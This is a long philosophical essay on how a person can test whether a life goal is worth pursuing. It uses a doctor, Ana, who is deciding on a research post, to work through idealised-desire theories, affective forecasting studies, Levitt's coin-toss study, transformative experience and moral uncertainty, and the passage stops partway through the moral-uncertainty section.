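
Ana may feel differently about the post once she learns how many laboratories are working on the disease. She couldn't have learned this by comparing her judgments with each other. Some philosophers think a goal is good for Ana if she would want it, or would want herself to want it, once she knew enough and was thinking clearly. A person's idealised values are what she would value if her information and reasoning were improved in some such way.

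*Ideal Decisions* (2005) quotes the philosopher Peter Railton on the doubt behind this test. Railton says that people who wonder whether something they want is really good for them usually feel that they know too little about it, themselves or the world, or that they aren't thinking well about what they do know. Any of these could be true of Ana.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives two cases. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they would be unhappy together. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want to try it, although he would love it. So people can want what is bad for them and fail to want what is good for them.

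### Brandt, Railton and Lewis

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a rival to reflective equilibrium that he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, to see which of her desires survive. In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett explains that Brandt took from real therapies only the parts that rely on facts and logic. Brandt excluded evaluative language, rewards and punishments, artificially induced relaxation and the influence of anyone's prestige, because any of these could introduce someone else's values.

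Brandt focused on what people want for its own sake. He called such a desire rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy or if the therapy would produce it, and irrational if it would not survive. He proposed that philosophers could replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire.

One problem is that some desires survive because no fact can change them. An alcoholic may know that he has lost his family, job and friends because of his drinking, and still crave a drink. Brandt anticipated this and accepted that a desire someone learned very firmly in childhood could count as rational. Sennett thinks this was a serious mistake, and suggests that Brandt could have called a desire rational only if the facts would create or strengthen it, and non-rational if they would have no effect. Ana should therefore notice whether her ambition grows as she learns about research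 or stays the same.

Railton's 1986 version, quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), has an extra step. We imagine giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with all the facts about his constitution, abilities, history and circumstances. We then ask this idealized person, A+, what he would want A to want if he were in A's actual position.

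The extra step is meant to avoid the conditional fallacy, which here means assuming that whatever a person would want in an improved condition is good for her in her present one. An Ana who knew everything would already know how the kidney disease progresses, so she could hardly want to find out. The real Ana clearly still has something to gain from finding out, and Ana+ could want her to look for the answer. Ana+ could also allow for Ana's weaknesses, and recommend a more modest goal if she knew that Ana would give up after one bad year.

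In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) notes that Railton wants value to consist in natural facts that don't depend on people's opinions. Whether research was good for Ana would then be a fact about her even if she never worked it out.

In *Dispositional theories of value* (2009, first published in 1989), Lewis defines a value roughly as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, and conditions are ideal when a person imagines the thing as fully as possible. Sobel points out that Lewis doesn't require the person to know every truth, only to be able to imagine with complete accuracy.

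These versions can disagree about Ana. Murphy (1999) observes that Brandt requires only established facts, while Railton requires full information. Suppose a laboratory abroad will explain the disease next spring but has told nobody. Ana+ would know this, but Ana could complete Brandt's procedure without learning it. Or suppose learning the facts made Ana long for fame, and she wished it hadn't. The longing would pass Brandt's test because she would have it, but fail Lewis's because she wouldn't want to have it.

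### Can one person take in the facts?

Brandt thought his test could settle practical questions. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt recommends that the professor ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy.

Velleman objects that the result depends on how the professor represents the facts to himself. The professor could study a table of winter temperatures or watch a film of a beach in January. Both could be accurate, but the film might make him want to move and the table might not. Brandt asks for an "ideally vivid" representation, but there may be no single ideal way to present a fact. If different accurate presentations would lead the professor to different choices, there is no one thing he would want once informed.

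A defender could require the person to consider every way of presenting the facts. But he would still have to take them in some order and dwell on some more than others, which could affect whether he keeps the goal. Velleman's objection is also awkward for the defender because it applies even to someone with very few facts to learn.

Sobel raised a different difficulty in a 1994 paper. To compare possible lives, an informed self has to know what each would be like to live. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has already had many kisses can't find out what a kiss would be like for a person who had never kissed anyone, so she can't sample all her possible first kisses one after another.

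*Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, describes the alternative that Sobel considered, in which the informed self forgets each life before starting the next. This self may reach different verdicts at different times, which then have to be combined somehow. The summary replies that Sobel's objection assumes an adviser who never makes mistakes, and that a few gaps and contradictions matter little if the adviser only has to be fairly accurate. It cites a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who defends a rough ranking of lives on the grounds that people already manage with rough rankings of ice cream.

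Lives may be harder to compare than ice cream flavours, though. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the appeal of a viewpoint from which people could see all their possible lives at once, but doubts that anyone could occupy it. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that choosing liquorice over peach doesn't change a person's tastes, whereas someone choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity is also choosing which feelings to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, your better-informed self would have to change so completely from one to the other that it had no personality of its own with which to prefer either.

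Ana's two careers differ less, but they could still change what she notices and enjoys. After twenty years on the wards or in a laboratory, she might find the other work dull. Norlin seems right that Rosati shows an ideal adviser is hard to imagine, without showing that one is impossible. But anyone who wants to define a person's good by such an adviser's preferences still has to explain how the adviser could have any.

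### Why should its opinion count?

Even if Ana+ could exist, Ana might not care what Ana+ thought. Rosati argues that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about, and an adviser who understood everything might care about different things. In Norlin's example, a woman hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her adviser has to empathise with the friends to understand how this affects them. But if the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what the adviser wants. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her loves it.

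Rosati also argues that these accounts identify a person with her current motivations, even though she may have an ideal of herself that conflicts with them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are themselves part of what motivates her. This reply helps if Ana already wishes she were more curious, but not if she has no wish to become anything like her adviser.

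Loeb (1995) grants that full-information theories have strong intuitive appeal, but he too questions the authority of an informed self's judgments. The informed self could need many lifetimes to learn enough, and its opinion might keep changing as it learned more. Limiting its knowledge to the science of the person's own day would avoid this, but then what was good for someone would depend implausibly on when she lived.

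In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked the more basic question of why subjectivists should care about improving Ana's desires before using them to decide what is good for her. A person who wants to know the time has good reason to keep a fresh battery in her watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if the watch's reading determined the time, as subjectivists think Ana's desires determine what is good for her, the reading would be correct even with a flat battery.

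Enoch thinks subjectivists face a dilemma. If they rely on actual desires, they must say that marrying the wrong man is good for the woman who longs to marry him. Relying on informed desires gives better answers, but the obvious reason for wanting information is that it helps people find out what was already good for them, which is what realists believe. *Ideal Decisions* similarly asks whether something is good for a person because her ideal self would choose it, or whether her ideal self would choose it because it is good.

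Enoch allows subjectivists one exception. They can appeal to how people actually settle such questions, which is by trying to imagine their options more fully, as long as they admit that they are revising the ordinary idea of value. Sobel replies that many prominent subjectivists were already doing this, so Enoch's conclusion is less damaging than it appears.

Sobel's main reply is that a desire based on a false picture isn't for the thing as it is. If Ana pictures research as a series of exciting afternoons, she wants the exciting afternoons, and the post may not offer many. Sobel compares the test to carefully finding out which ice cream someone likes best. The researchers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order in which she tastes them. These precautions help her learn what each flavour tastes like, and she then chooses by her own liking, without anyone deciding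 beforehand which flavour ought to win.

Enoch stood by his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, while others, including Fumagalli in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, still defend views of this general kind. Sobel's reply seems to explain why a subjectivist would correct Ana's picture of research. It doesn't explain as easily why her ideal self should also be calm or sympathetic, unless she needs those qualities to understand her options. Sobel also assumes that when Ana learns more and her desires change, she has found out what she really wants, but she might instead have become someone who wants something else.

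### Which better-informed version?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has developed this last worry into a general argument against treating idealised values as an authority, though something like the view he criticises had been his own best guess about the nature of value. He points out that a person's values aren't stored somewhere in the mind where someone could look them up and hold them fixed while adding information. People have a tangle of desires, intuitions and habits, which the ideal procedure is supposed to turn into consistent values. So the procedure can change a person's values, and it's hard to say which changes are improvements.

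Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her ideal self has read the book, she is wrong to be an altruist. If not, her ideal self is avoiding something she could learn from. Readers of the book think they have seen the truth, but to outsiders they look brainwashed.

Ana needs a way to choose the procedure that defines her ideal self. She could look for a procedure that is right for everyone, whatever they want. The most plausible candidate is giving people all the facts, but the values they end up with might depend on the order in which they learn them. Carlsmith also thinks the extra facts might not help with the hardest conflicts. If Ana is torn between discovery and her patients now, she could learn everything and still be torn. Her values may be under-defined, meaning that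 no fact about her, including what she would think after ideal reflection, settles them uniquely.

Or she could use whichever procedure she already favours. But she may be torn about that too, and she could be wrong to favour it. It's also unclear why her preference for calm reflection should overrule her attachment to the wards when she has both.

The remaining option is to use whichever idealisation procedure your idealised self would favour, but this is circular because you need a procedure to determine what that self would favour. It doesn't help much to require that the person a procedure produces would approve of it, because a thoroughly brainwashed person may be grateful for the brainwashing.

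Carlsmith also objects that the view makes people too passive. Suppose Ana had all the facts and asked what she should do. The answer "whatever you would do with all the facts" wouldn't help her, because she already has them and still has to choose. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by making such choices, and that Ana is free to reject her ideal self's opinion.

Carlsmith still sees some use in imagining better-informed versions of yourself. People can be wrong about how to get what they want, and they can treat these imagined selves as advisers, giving each as much weight as they choose. The advisers may also agree about a lot. Few if any of Carlsmith's plausible ideal selves would want him to devote his life to eating bricks, so he can call that a mistake without knowing which of them is best. One imagined adviser he trusts is a ghost that can go anywhere and has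 unlimited patience, but isn't much cleverer than he is. He would trust it less as it became harder to understand.

Carlsmith seems right that the ideal self can't do everything subjectivists want it to do. But Ana mostly needs to know whether she is making a fairly ordinary mistake, and an adviser she can understand may be enough for that.

### Using the test without an ideal adviser

If the test is a definition of value, a goal is good *because* the ideal self would favour it, so it matters a great deal whether that self could exist and give one answer. If the test is a heuristic, it only has to help Ana choose better than she would with what she knows now. She is choosing between two lives, so she doesn't have to compare every life she could lead. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require people to know everything about their options, and that Rosati might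 accept an account that required them to know everything they are capable of knowing.

Realists also have a straightforward reason to use the heuristic, which Enoch's watch example illustrates. If people tend to recognise what is worthwhile more reliably when they are well informed, then what an informed Ana would want is evidence about what is worth wanting. A subjectivist would use the same exercise to check that Ana wants the thing itself and not a nicer version she has imagined.

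Ana can start by listing her assumptions about research. For each one, she can ask what she would want if it were false and how she could check it before the offer expires.

| What Ana assumes | If she is wrong | How she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years is usually enough to find something out | She may be hoping for a result that few people get | Trace what former members of the group found, including those who left |
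| Most of the work is thinking about the disease | She may like the idea of research more than doing it | Ask two members what they did each day last week |
| A finding would soon help patients | She may want it partly for the sake of treatment | Ask how long the group's earlier findings took to reach a ward |
| She could return to medicine afterwards | The post is riskier, but the goal may be as good as before | Ask the hospital |

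The last row is there because Ana could easily spend the whole month on facts about the job. Whether she can return matters a lot to her decision, but it has very little bearing on whether finding something out is worthwhile. To test the goal, she should start with the facts she is least sure of and that would most change what she wants.

Reading each answer once probably isn't enough. Brandt advised returning to the facts repeatedly, so Ana could think about them after both good and bad days on the ward. She should also follow his rule against being swayed by prestige. If the head of the group tells her over dinner that the work is thrilling, she learns how that person feels about it, but the account of last week is better evidence of what the work would be like for her.

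Velleman's objection still applies, but Ana can take precautions. If she learns that a third of projects fail, she can picture a particular person packing up after four years with nothing to publish. If the figure doesn't bother her but the picture does, she shouldn't assume the picture reveals her true feelings. She could picture one of the successful projects in the same detail and see what she thinks then.

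She can get some of the rest from people who have had the same goal. Sobel points out that people in a strange town ask locals about restaurants, preferably locals with similar tastes, and don't find the advice alien. Ana could talk to doctors who moved into research and stayed, doctors who moved and came back, and doctors who turned down a similar post. The group will happily introduce her to the first kind. She will have to find the others herself, and they are more likely to know the drawbacks.

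Researchers' advice has the weakness that Rosati identified, because doing research may have changed what they care about. So Ana should ask what they were like at thirty and what they expected to enjoy. She can also borrow Railton's extra step and ask "Would you want me to want this?" rather than "Are you glad you did it?", since a researcher who loves her work may still think that someone like Ana would be miserable doing it.

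Suppose Ana finds that only three of twelve former members answered the question they came with, and that most of the others answered a smaller one. She thinks about this several times over two weeks. Hoping for a famous breakthrough starts to seem silly to her, but she still likes the idea of working out one small thing about the disease. This counts in favour of the more modest goal, and counts more if she likes that idea more than she did before.

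The two former doctors she speaks to disagree about whether she should want even that. One thinks the small answers were worth the years, while the other wishes he had stayed on the wards. They agree that nobody should do it for the recognition, so Ana can take that seriously without deciding which of them is the better judge. Both also tell her that they had expected to miss their patients but were quite wrong about how much.

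## What can be learned by trying a goal before committing to it?

The two former doctors found out how much they would miss their patients only by leaving them. Ana could learn some things without giving up her job, because she has two weeks' leave and the research group will let her spend it in the laboratory before she gives her answer. She will certainly learn something about the work, but she can learn whether her goal is worth pursuing only if experience is evidence about value.

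### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill thought people could test ideas about how to live by living according to them. In a passage that Lee (2003) quotes in *Experiments in Living*, he says there should be different experiments of living and that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically".

In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, Anderson (1991) treats Mill's early life as an experiment of this kind. His father brought him up to follow Jeremy Bentham, a hedonist who thought pleasures differ in amount but not in kind. Mill's goal was to reform society so that people would be happier. When he was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about at once. He realised he wouldn't, and he was depressed for months. Reading Wordsworth helped him recover, and he came to believe that some pleasures are higher than others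 and that people have to cultivate their feelings to enjoy them.

Anderson argues that this counted against Bentham's conception of the good, because Mill had lived by it and it didn't help him understand why he had stopped caring about his goal or what he could do about it. His new conception helped him with both. Anderson compares ideas such as dignity and nobility to the theoretical terms of a science. Scientists can't observe everything in their theories, but they can ask whether a theory makes sense of what they do observe. In the same way, people can ask whether a conception of the good makes sense of their lives.

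A follower of Bentham could blame Mill's upbringing instead. His father had him learning Greek at three, and an overworked twenty-year-old might lose interest in any goal. Mill might also have recovered without Wordsworth. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, notes how first-personal this kind of experiment is. That is a serious weakness if Mill wants to prove Bentham wrong to everyone, but it matters less for Ana, who mainly wants to know how she should live.

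### Pleasure as evidence

*Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (Millgram, 1993) describes how people can learn new goals without a breakdown. In its example, Michelle works for a company that looks after plants in offices. One of her trees had lost nearly all its leaves, and she tried to revive it because a new one would be expensive for the company. When the tree recovered, she was thrilled. She decided that she liked the challenge of bringing living things back to health, and that her next job would involve it. Reviving the tree had given her a new final goal.

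Millgram treats Michelle's pleasure as evidence that the work was desirable. He compares it to the conviction people have when they see milk in the refrigerator. They have good reason to believe the milk is there, although they could be mistaken and don't infer it from anything else they believe. Michelle then generalised from one tree to other living things, as people generalise from other observations. Millgram calls this kind of learning practical induction.

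A hedonist would say that Michelle wanted pleasure all along and has found another way to get it. Millgram replies that Michelle wants to look after trees, which is different from wanting the pleasure of doing so. Similarly, people who investigate a question usually end up more convinced of something, but they were trying to find the truth rather than to feel convinced.

The comparison with eyesight may make pleasure seem more reliable than it is. People can check what they see by touching it or asking someone else to look, and they nearly always agree. They agree much less about what is enjoyable. Street would also ask why anyone should expect creatures shaped by natural selection to enjoy what is truly worth doing. Millgram accepts that pleasure can mislead, as it does drug addicts, but points out that eyesight can too. A subjectivist can accept his examples more easily, because Michelle's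 pleasure is decent evidence of what she cares about even if it's no guide to what is valuable in itself.

### A bad month or a bad goal?

Unpleasant experiences can count against a goal. Millgram's example is Pat, who worked as a waitress in New York while trying to become a dancer. She began each job eagerly, soon found things to hate about it, and fought with her boss until he fired her. Eventually she struggled to pay her rent and run errands, and cried all the time. It took her a long time to work out why. She quit on the first day of a new job, before taking an order, and now works for an architect and dances in the evenings.

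A bad boss or a bad year probably didn't explain Pat's trouble with waitressing, because her bosses kept changing and each job lasted less time than the one before. She also noticed that some other things in her life were going well, which would be surprising if her mood were the whole problem.

Ana can't try a series of jobs in two weeks, so she could easily mistake a bad fortnight for a bad goal. Danckert (2023) proposes that boredom indicates a mismatch between what people are doing and their abilities and desires. The task may be too easy, too hard, or not meaningful enough to them. Ana could be bored because she is labelling tubes, or because she can't follow a seminar on protein folding. Neither would be strong evidence against her goal. She would have stronger evidence if she understood the work and still didn't care how it turned out.

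A good fortnight could mislead Ana as well. Visitors often get the interesting jobs, and nobody blames them when an experiment fails. After three years of night shifts, she might also enjoy the fortnight mainly because work finished at six.

### How well people predict their feelings

Ana wouldn't need a trial if she could predict how she would feel as a researcher. Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasts. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) studied assistant professors at the University of Texas who did not yet know whether they would get tenure, a permanent post.

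Thirty-three of them predicted how happy they would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, at various times after getting tenure or failing to get it. The researchers compared these predictions with the happiness of 47 people who had got tenure and 20 who had failed to get it.

| Outcome | Years since decision | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure | 1–5 | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Tenure | 6–10 | 5.65 | 5.82 |
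| No tenure | 1–5 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| No tenure | 6–10 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected to be much less happy in the first five years without tenure than people in that position were. They also seem to have overestimated how much happier tenure would make them in those years. Their predictions for later years were about right.

Gilbert and colleagues suggest several reasons for such errors. People focus on one event and forget how much else will be going on in their lives. They also underestimate how well they will cope with bad news, a mistake the researchers call immune neglect.

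The 4.71 in the table comes from only seven people, and different people made the predictions and the reports. Gilbert and colleagues note that the people who most dreaded failing may have worked hardest to get tenure, so those who failed may have minded least. To avoid this problem, they questioned the same voters before and after the 1994 election for governor of Texas. Supporters of the losing candidate had predicted an average happiness of 4.07 a month after a defeat, but reported 5.33. They had also come to think better of the winner, who hadn't taken office yet. However, the researchers could reach only 25 of their 57 voters for the second survey.

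The wording of the questions may also have exaggerated the error. The voters predicted how happy they would be in general if their candidate lost, and later reported how happy they were in general, in answer to a question that didn't mention the election. In 2012, the psychologist Linda Levine and her colleagues argued that people take the first question to be about their feelings towards the result. When the researchers asked explicitly about those feelings both times, people's predictions were fairly accurate.

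Gilbert and colleagues had already discussed the difference in wording and argued that people make a real mistake if they forget how little they will think about an event later. Both sides may be right. Ana might correctly predict how much a failed project would hurt when she thought about it, but overestimate how often she would think about it.

The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) also lists a tendency for intense feelings to fade faster than mild ones. So Ana might get over a failed project sooner than a slight daily dislike of laboratory work. She is more likely to notice the dislike during a trial.

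These studies measured people's happiness, not whether their goals were worth pursuing. An academic who is happy four years after failing to get tenure may still have lost something important.

### How well people predict their values

Ana's values may also change over ten years. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argued in *The End of History Illusion* that people underestimate such changes. In one study, 2,717 people aged 18 to 68 rated the importance to them of ten basic values, such as success and security. Some then answered again as they would have ten years earlier, and the rest as they expected to in ten years.

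The researchers compared, for example, the changes that thirty-year-olds predicted with those that forty-year-olds remembered. On average, people predicted less change than those ten years older reported. The gap was smaller among older people but remained even among those over fifty.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the study relied on people's memories instead of measuring how much they had changed, so the older participants may have exaggerated their change. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out for personality, using a separate survey that tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, agreement between the two tests was 0.52. In the researchers' own sample, agreement with current personality was 0.51 for remembered personality and 0.65 for predicted personality. This suggests that people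 remembered the amount of change quite well and predicted too little. But the researchers reported no similar check for values.

Berreby describes another objection, from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose that each of someone's five favourite things has a 40% chance of changing. Her best guess about each is that it will stay the same, but she should expect two to change. Similarly, if Ana thinks she is as likely to come to care more about security as less, her best single prediction may be that she will care about it as much as she does now.

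Quoidbach and colleagues also asked 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person, or would change, over ten years, and again found a gap between reported and predicted change. Ellenberg's objection doesn't apply to this question, although Jarrett's still does. So Ana may well be underestimating how much her values will change, but the evidence is weaker for values than for personality.

### Levitt's coin tosses

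People who are unsure about a big change could be too cautious or too bold. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, tested this with a website where people could toss a virtual coin when struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit a job, end a relationship or go back to school. Heads usually meant making the change. Levitt collected 22,511 usable tosses over about a year and surveyed people two and six months after their toss.

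Six months after tossing a coin for an important decision, people who had made a change they were considering were about one point happier, on a ten-point scale, than people who hadn't. This alone doesn't show that the change made them happier, because people who quit their jobs, for example, may differ in many ways from those who stay. But chance decided who got heads, which meant making the change. If the heads group ended up happier, and the coin affected their happiness only by affecting what they did, the changes they made must be the reason.

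For important decisions, getting heads made people about 11 percentage points more likely to make the change. Most people would have done the same thing whichever way the coin fell, so the average difference in happiness between the heads and tails groups understates the effect on people the coin influenced. Levitt therefore divided that difference by the difference in the share of each group that made the change. His six-month figures imply that the heads group was about 0.24 points happier than the tails group. Dividing this by 0.112 gives an effect of about 2.15 points for people who made the change because of the coin.

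This effect is large but uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.9 to 3.4 points, and the estimate at two months was only 0.55, which could easily be due to chance. For quitting a job, the six-month estimate was 5.2 points, with an interval of about 0.7 to 9.7. Going back to school is probably the decision on Levitt's list closest to Ana's. Its estimated effect was almost exactly zero, with an interval of about 2.5 points either way.

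The participants were also unusual. Most came to the website through social media connected with *Freakonomics*, Levitt's popular series, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were also willing to use a coin toss to help them make decisions about their lives. Ana is torn, as they were, but the study doesn't show that people in general should quit their jobs more often.

Many participants didn't answer the later surveys. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six. The number fell partly because the experiment ended before some people were due to receive the second survey. About 30% of participants had named a friend or relative who could also answer questions about them, which helped him see who was missing.

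In the working paper version of *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) reports these checks for important decisions. Among people whose friends rated them happier than average, 83% of those who had made a change answered the six-month survey, compared with 68% of those who hadn't. He estimates that this kind of bias inflated the simple difference between the two groups by about 20%. It shouldn't much affect the estimate based on the coin, since he found no sign that happy people who got heads were especially likely to answer. But people who had followed the coin's advice were more likely to answer, so he probably overestimated how many people the coin influenced.

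People may also have exaggerated how well their changes turned out, perhaps even to themselves. Their friends' ratings supported the simple comparison but were too imprecise to check the estimate based on the coin, and friends may have believed what participants told them. The coin could also have affected people's happiness in other ways, for instance by making those who ignored it feel guilty.

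The study gives Ana a modest reason to ask whether she prefers the ward only because she is used to it. It is much weaker evidence on whether research is worth ten years, because Levitt asked people how happy and satisfied they were after a few months, not whether their new lives were more worthwhile.

### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't properly assess some choices in advance, however carefully they think. Paul (2019) imagines an invitation from Dracula to become a vampire. You could know as much about vampires as any human can and still not know what it would be like to be one.

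The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two ways an experience can change someone. People who taste durian for the first time learn what it's like and how much they value it. Becoming a parent can also change what someone cares about most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* uses the term for experiences that change people in both ways, and gives falling in love as another example.

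These experiences cause two problems for the standard way of making decisions, which is to estimate how good and how likely each outcome is. If you can't know what an outcome would be like for you, it's hard to say how good it would be. And if it would change your values, you have to decide whether to judge it by your present values or your future ones.

A short trial may not solve either problem. Looking after a friend's baby for two weeks can't show anyone what it is like to be a parent. *Expanding transformative experience* (2019) adds that many transformative experiences happen gradually, over long periods. Ana has spent two summers in a laboratory, so she knows more about research than a human knows about being a vampire. But she doesn't know what it's like to be four years into a project, or what she would care about by then.

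Paul suggests that people can choose a new life to discover what it is like and who they will become. That may be a good reason to try something, but it applies to almost any unfamiliar life, so Ana could give the same reason for joining a monastery.

#### Testimony and statistics

Some of Paul's critics reply that people can rely on others' experiences instead of imagining their own. If most doctors who moved into research are glad they did, Ana has some reason to think she would be glad too. Paul worries that people who decide this way leave their own point of view out of one of the most important decisions of their lives. A statistic may also be a poor guide to how a particular person will react.

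The critics seem right that testimony can still be useful. People take medicines based on trial results without knowing exactly how the drugs will make them feel. But, as with the researchers' advice, the experience may have changed what people value. Suppose nine in ten doctors who changed careers are glad they did, and the same share of those who stayed are glad they stayed. If each group came to value the work they do, their satisfaction gives Ana no reason to choose one career over the other.

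#### Pettigrew on past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew addresses the question of whose values should count. He proposes that a person should consider how much her past, present and future selves would value each option, give each self a weight, and add up the weighted scores. Her future self will depend on which option she chooses. Ana might give these scores out of ten:

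| Whose values | Research | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Ana at twenty | 8 | 4 |
| Ana now | 5 | 6 |
| Ana at forty, after making that choice | 9 | 8 |

Suppose she gives these selves weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Research then scores 6.9 and medicine 6.6. If she moves half of her future self's weight to her present self, research scores 6.1 and medicine 6.2. So her answer depends on how much she should defer to her future self, and Pettigrew leaves people a good deal of freedom in setting the weights.

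Paul could object that Ana can't know her future scores. Pettigrew replies that she can be uncertain about them and assign probabilities, as she does with other things she doesn't know. She would also have to assume that a 9 means the same to each of her selves. Another problem is that if Ana gave enough weight to her future self, a cult would score very well if it reliably made its members ecstatic about it.

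#### Callard on aspiration

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), thinks people often work towards a new value for years while only partly understanding it. She doubts that they usually acquire new values through one big choice. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music but doesn't yet. The student might get through a symphony by promising herself chocolate at the end. She knows that the chocolate isn't really the point, and that there is something in the music she can't hear yet.

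Callard calls the student's reason for listening "proleptic", meaning that it depends on a value the student expects to understand better later. Callard contrasts aspiration with ambition, which aims at something the person already understands. Ana's wish to see her name on a famous paper would be an ambition. Her wish to understand a disease the way good scientists do may be an aspiration.

If Callard is right, Ana shouldn't expect to appreciate research fully after two weeks. But this also makes her goal harder to test. She could explain away every dull day by saying she hasn't learned to appreciate the work yet, and someone who aspired to something worthless could say the same.

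One way around this problem is to look for progress. A student who is learning to love music should start to notice things she used to miss, and should need less chocolate. If she needs more chocolate each week, she has some reason to think music isn't for her, or that she should try a different class.

### A trial for Ana

Ana's goal is more modest than at the start of the month. She now wants to help discover something about the kidney disease, even if no one hears of her part in it. Before she tries out this goal, she should write down what would count against it and give a copy to a friend. Otherwise she could decide afterwards that whatever happened was a good sign.

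She should ask for an ordinary share of the work, preferably on a project that is going badly and won't carry her name. She could spend one week with each of two researchers, so that she doesn't mistake her feelings about one person's company for her feelings about the work. Every evening she can note what she did, how well she slept the night before, how absorbed she was and what she wanted to find out next. She should keep the same notes during a normal week on the ward, because otherwise she would be comparing the laboratory with her memory of medicine.

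| What happens | What it would show |
|---|---|
| She stops caring about the results, even when she is rested and understands the work | Evidence against the goal for her, since tiredness and confusion don't explain it |
| She dislikes the laboratory work but still wants to know the answer | Evidence against the post; she could study the disease through hospital records instead |
| She enjoys one week and hates the other | Probably more about the people or tasks than the goal |
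| She mostly looks forward to presenting her results | Evidence that she wants recognition more than she thought |
| She is often bored, but her questions become more precise and she wants to go back | Some support for the goal, especially if Callard is right |
| She loves everything from the first morning | Weak support, because the work is new and she has no responsibility for it |

Ana can use rough probabilities to see how much a result should change her mind. Suppose she starts out 50% confident that the goal suits her. She thinks there is a 20% chance that she will stop caring about the results even on good days if the goal suits her, and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Then her confidence should fall to 25% if she stops caring on good days, and rise to about 67% if she still cares.

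Ordinary boredom would be much weaker evidence. If she has a 50% chance of being bored when the goal suits her and a 70% chance when it doesn't, being bored should lower her confidence only to about 42%. The numbers are guesses, but they show why she should look at her good days instead of just counting the dull ones. She can also use them to judge whether the trial is worth two weeks of leave.

If Ana loses interest, she won't have shown that discoveries are worthless. Research may be like Sanskrit philology, valuable but not for her. Even if she enjoys every day in the laboratory, she may still be right to feel that she would be deserting her patients.

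## How should one act while unsure which goals are right?

Suppose Ana's two weeks in the laboratory go well. She still wants to know why the kidney disease progresses, and she now understands the job much better. But she has to answer in three days, and she can't decide whether helping to discover something matters more than looking after the patients she already has. This is value uncertainty, so more facts about the two careers may not settle it.

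Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, gives several reasons not to resolve uncertainty about which goals are right by picking a side and declaring oneself certain. Thoughtful people still disagree about basic moral questions after centuries of argument, and practices that earlier societies accepted, such as slavery, now seem repugnant. People are also generally overconfident. When researchers ask for a range that is 90% likely to contain some date or quantity, the right answer falls outside the range far more than a tenth of the time. Nobody can check moral judgments this way, but they may well suffer from the same bias.

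Most of the literature is about uncertainty between moral theories, but its rules also apply to uncertainty about what makes a life go well. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine Rebecca, who thinks a good life is equally likely to consist in pleasure or in self-realisation. She can choose a life of decadence, a life of secluded study, or a middle path with almost as much pleasure as the first and almost as much self-realisation as the second. They think she clearly should take the middle path, even though she is certain that it isn't the best of the three.

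### Ana's options on two views

Suppose the research group also offers Ana a half-time post, which would let her spend the rest of the week on her ward. She is torn over whether adding to knowledge (the discovery view) or looking after her patients (the care view) is the best use of her thirties. She is 51% confident in the discovery view and 49% in the care view.

The table shows the choiceworthiness of each option, meaning how strongly each view favours it. The numbers come from an example that Lloyd uses to compare rules in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*.

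| Option | Discovery view (51%) | Care view (49%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time research | 10 | −10 |
| Half-time post | 9 | 9 |
| Stay on the ward | −10 | 10 |

### Following the most credible view

The simplest rule is to act on whichever view you find most credible, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory. Under this rule, Ana would take the full-time post. The best argument for it is that she never has to compare a score of 10 on one view with a score of 10 on another, a comparison that may be impossible.

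But what she should do under the rule depends on how she counts her views. When she worked through her judgments about discovery, she found that she might value either finding things out or adding to what people know. If she counts these as separate views, with 26% and 25% of her confidence, the care view becomes her favourite at 49%. Under the rule, she should now stay on the ward, although she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

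Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, would count two views as one only if Ana were certain that following either would always lead her to the same choice. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this standard divides people's views much too finely. Someone could be 98% confident that equality matters but split that confidence evenly among 98 slightly different versions of the idea, at 1% each. If she gave the remaining 2% to a single view on which equality doesn't matter, she would have to follow that view under the rule.

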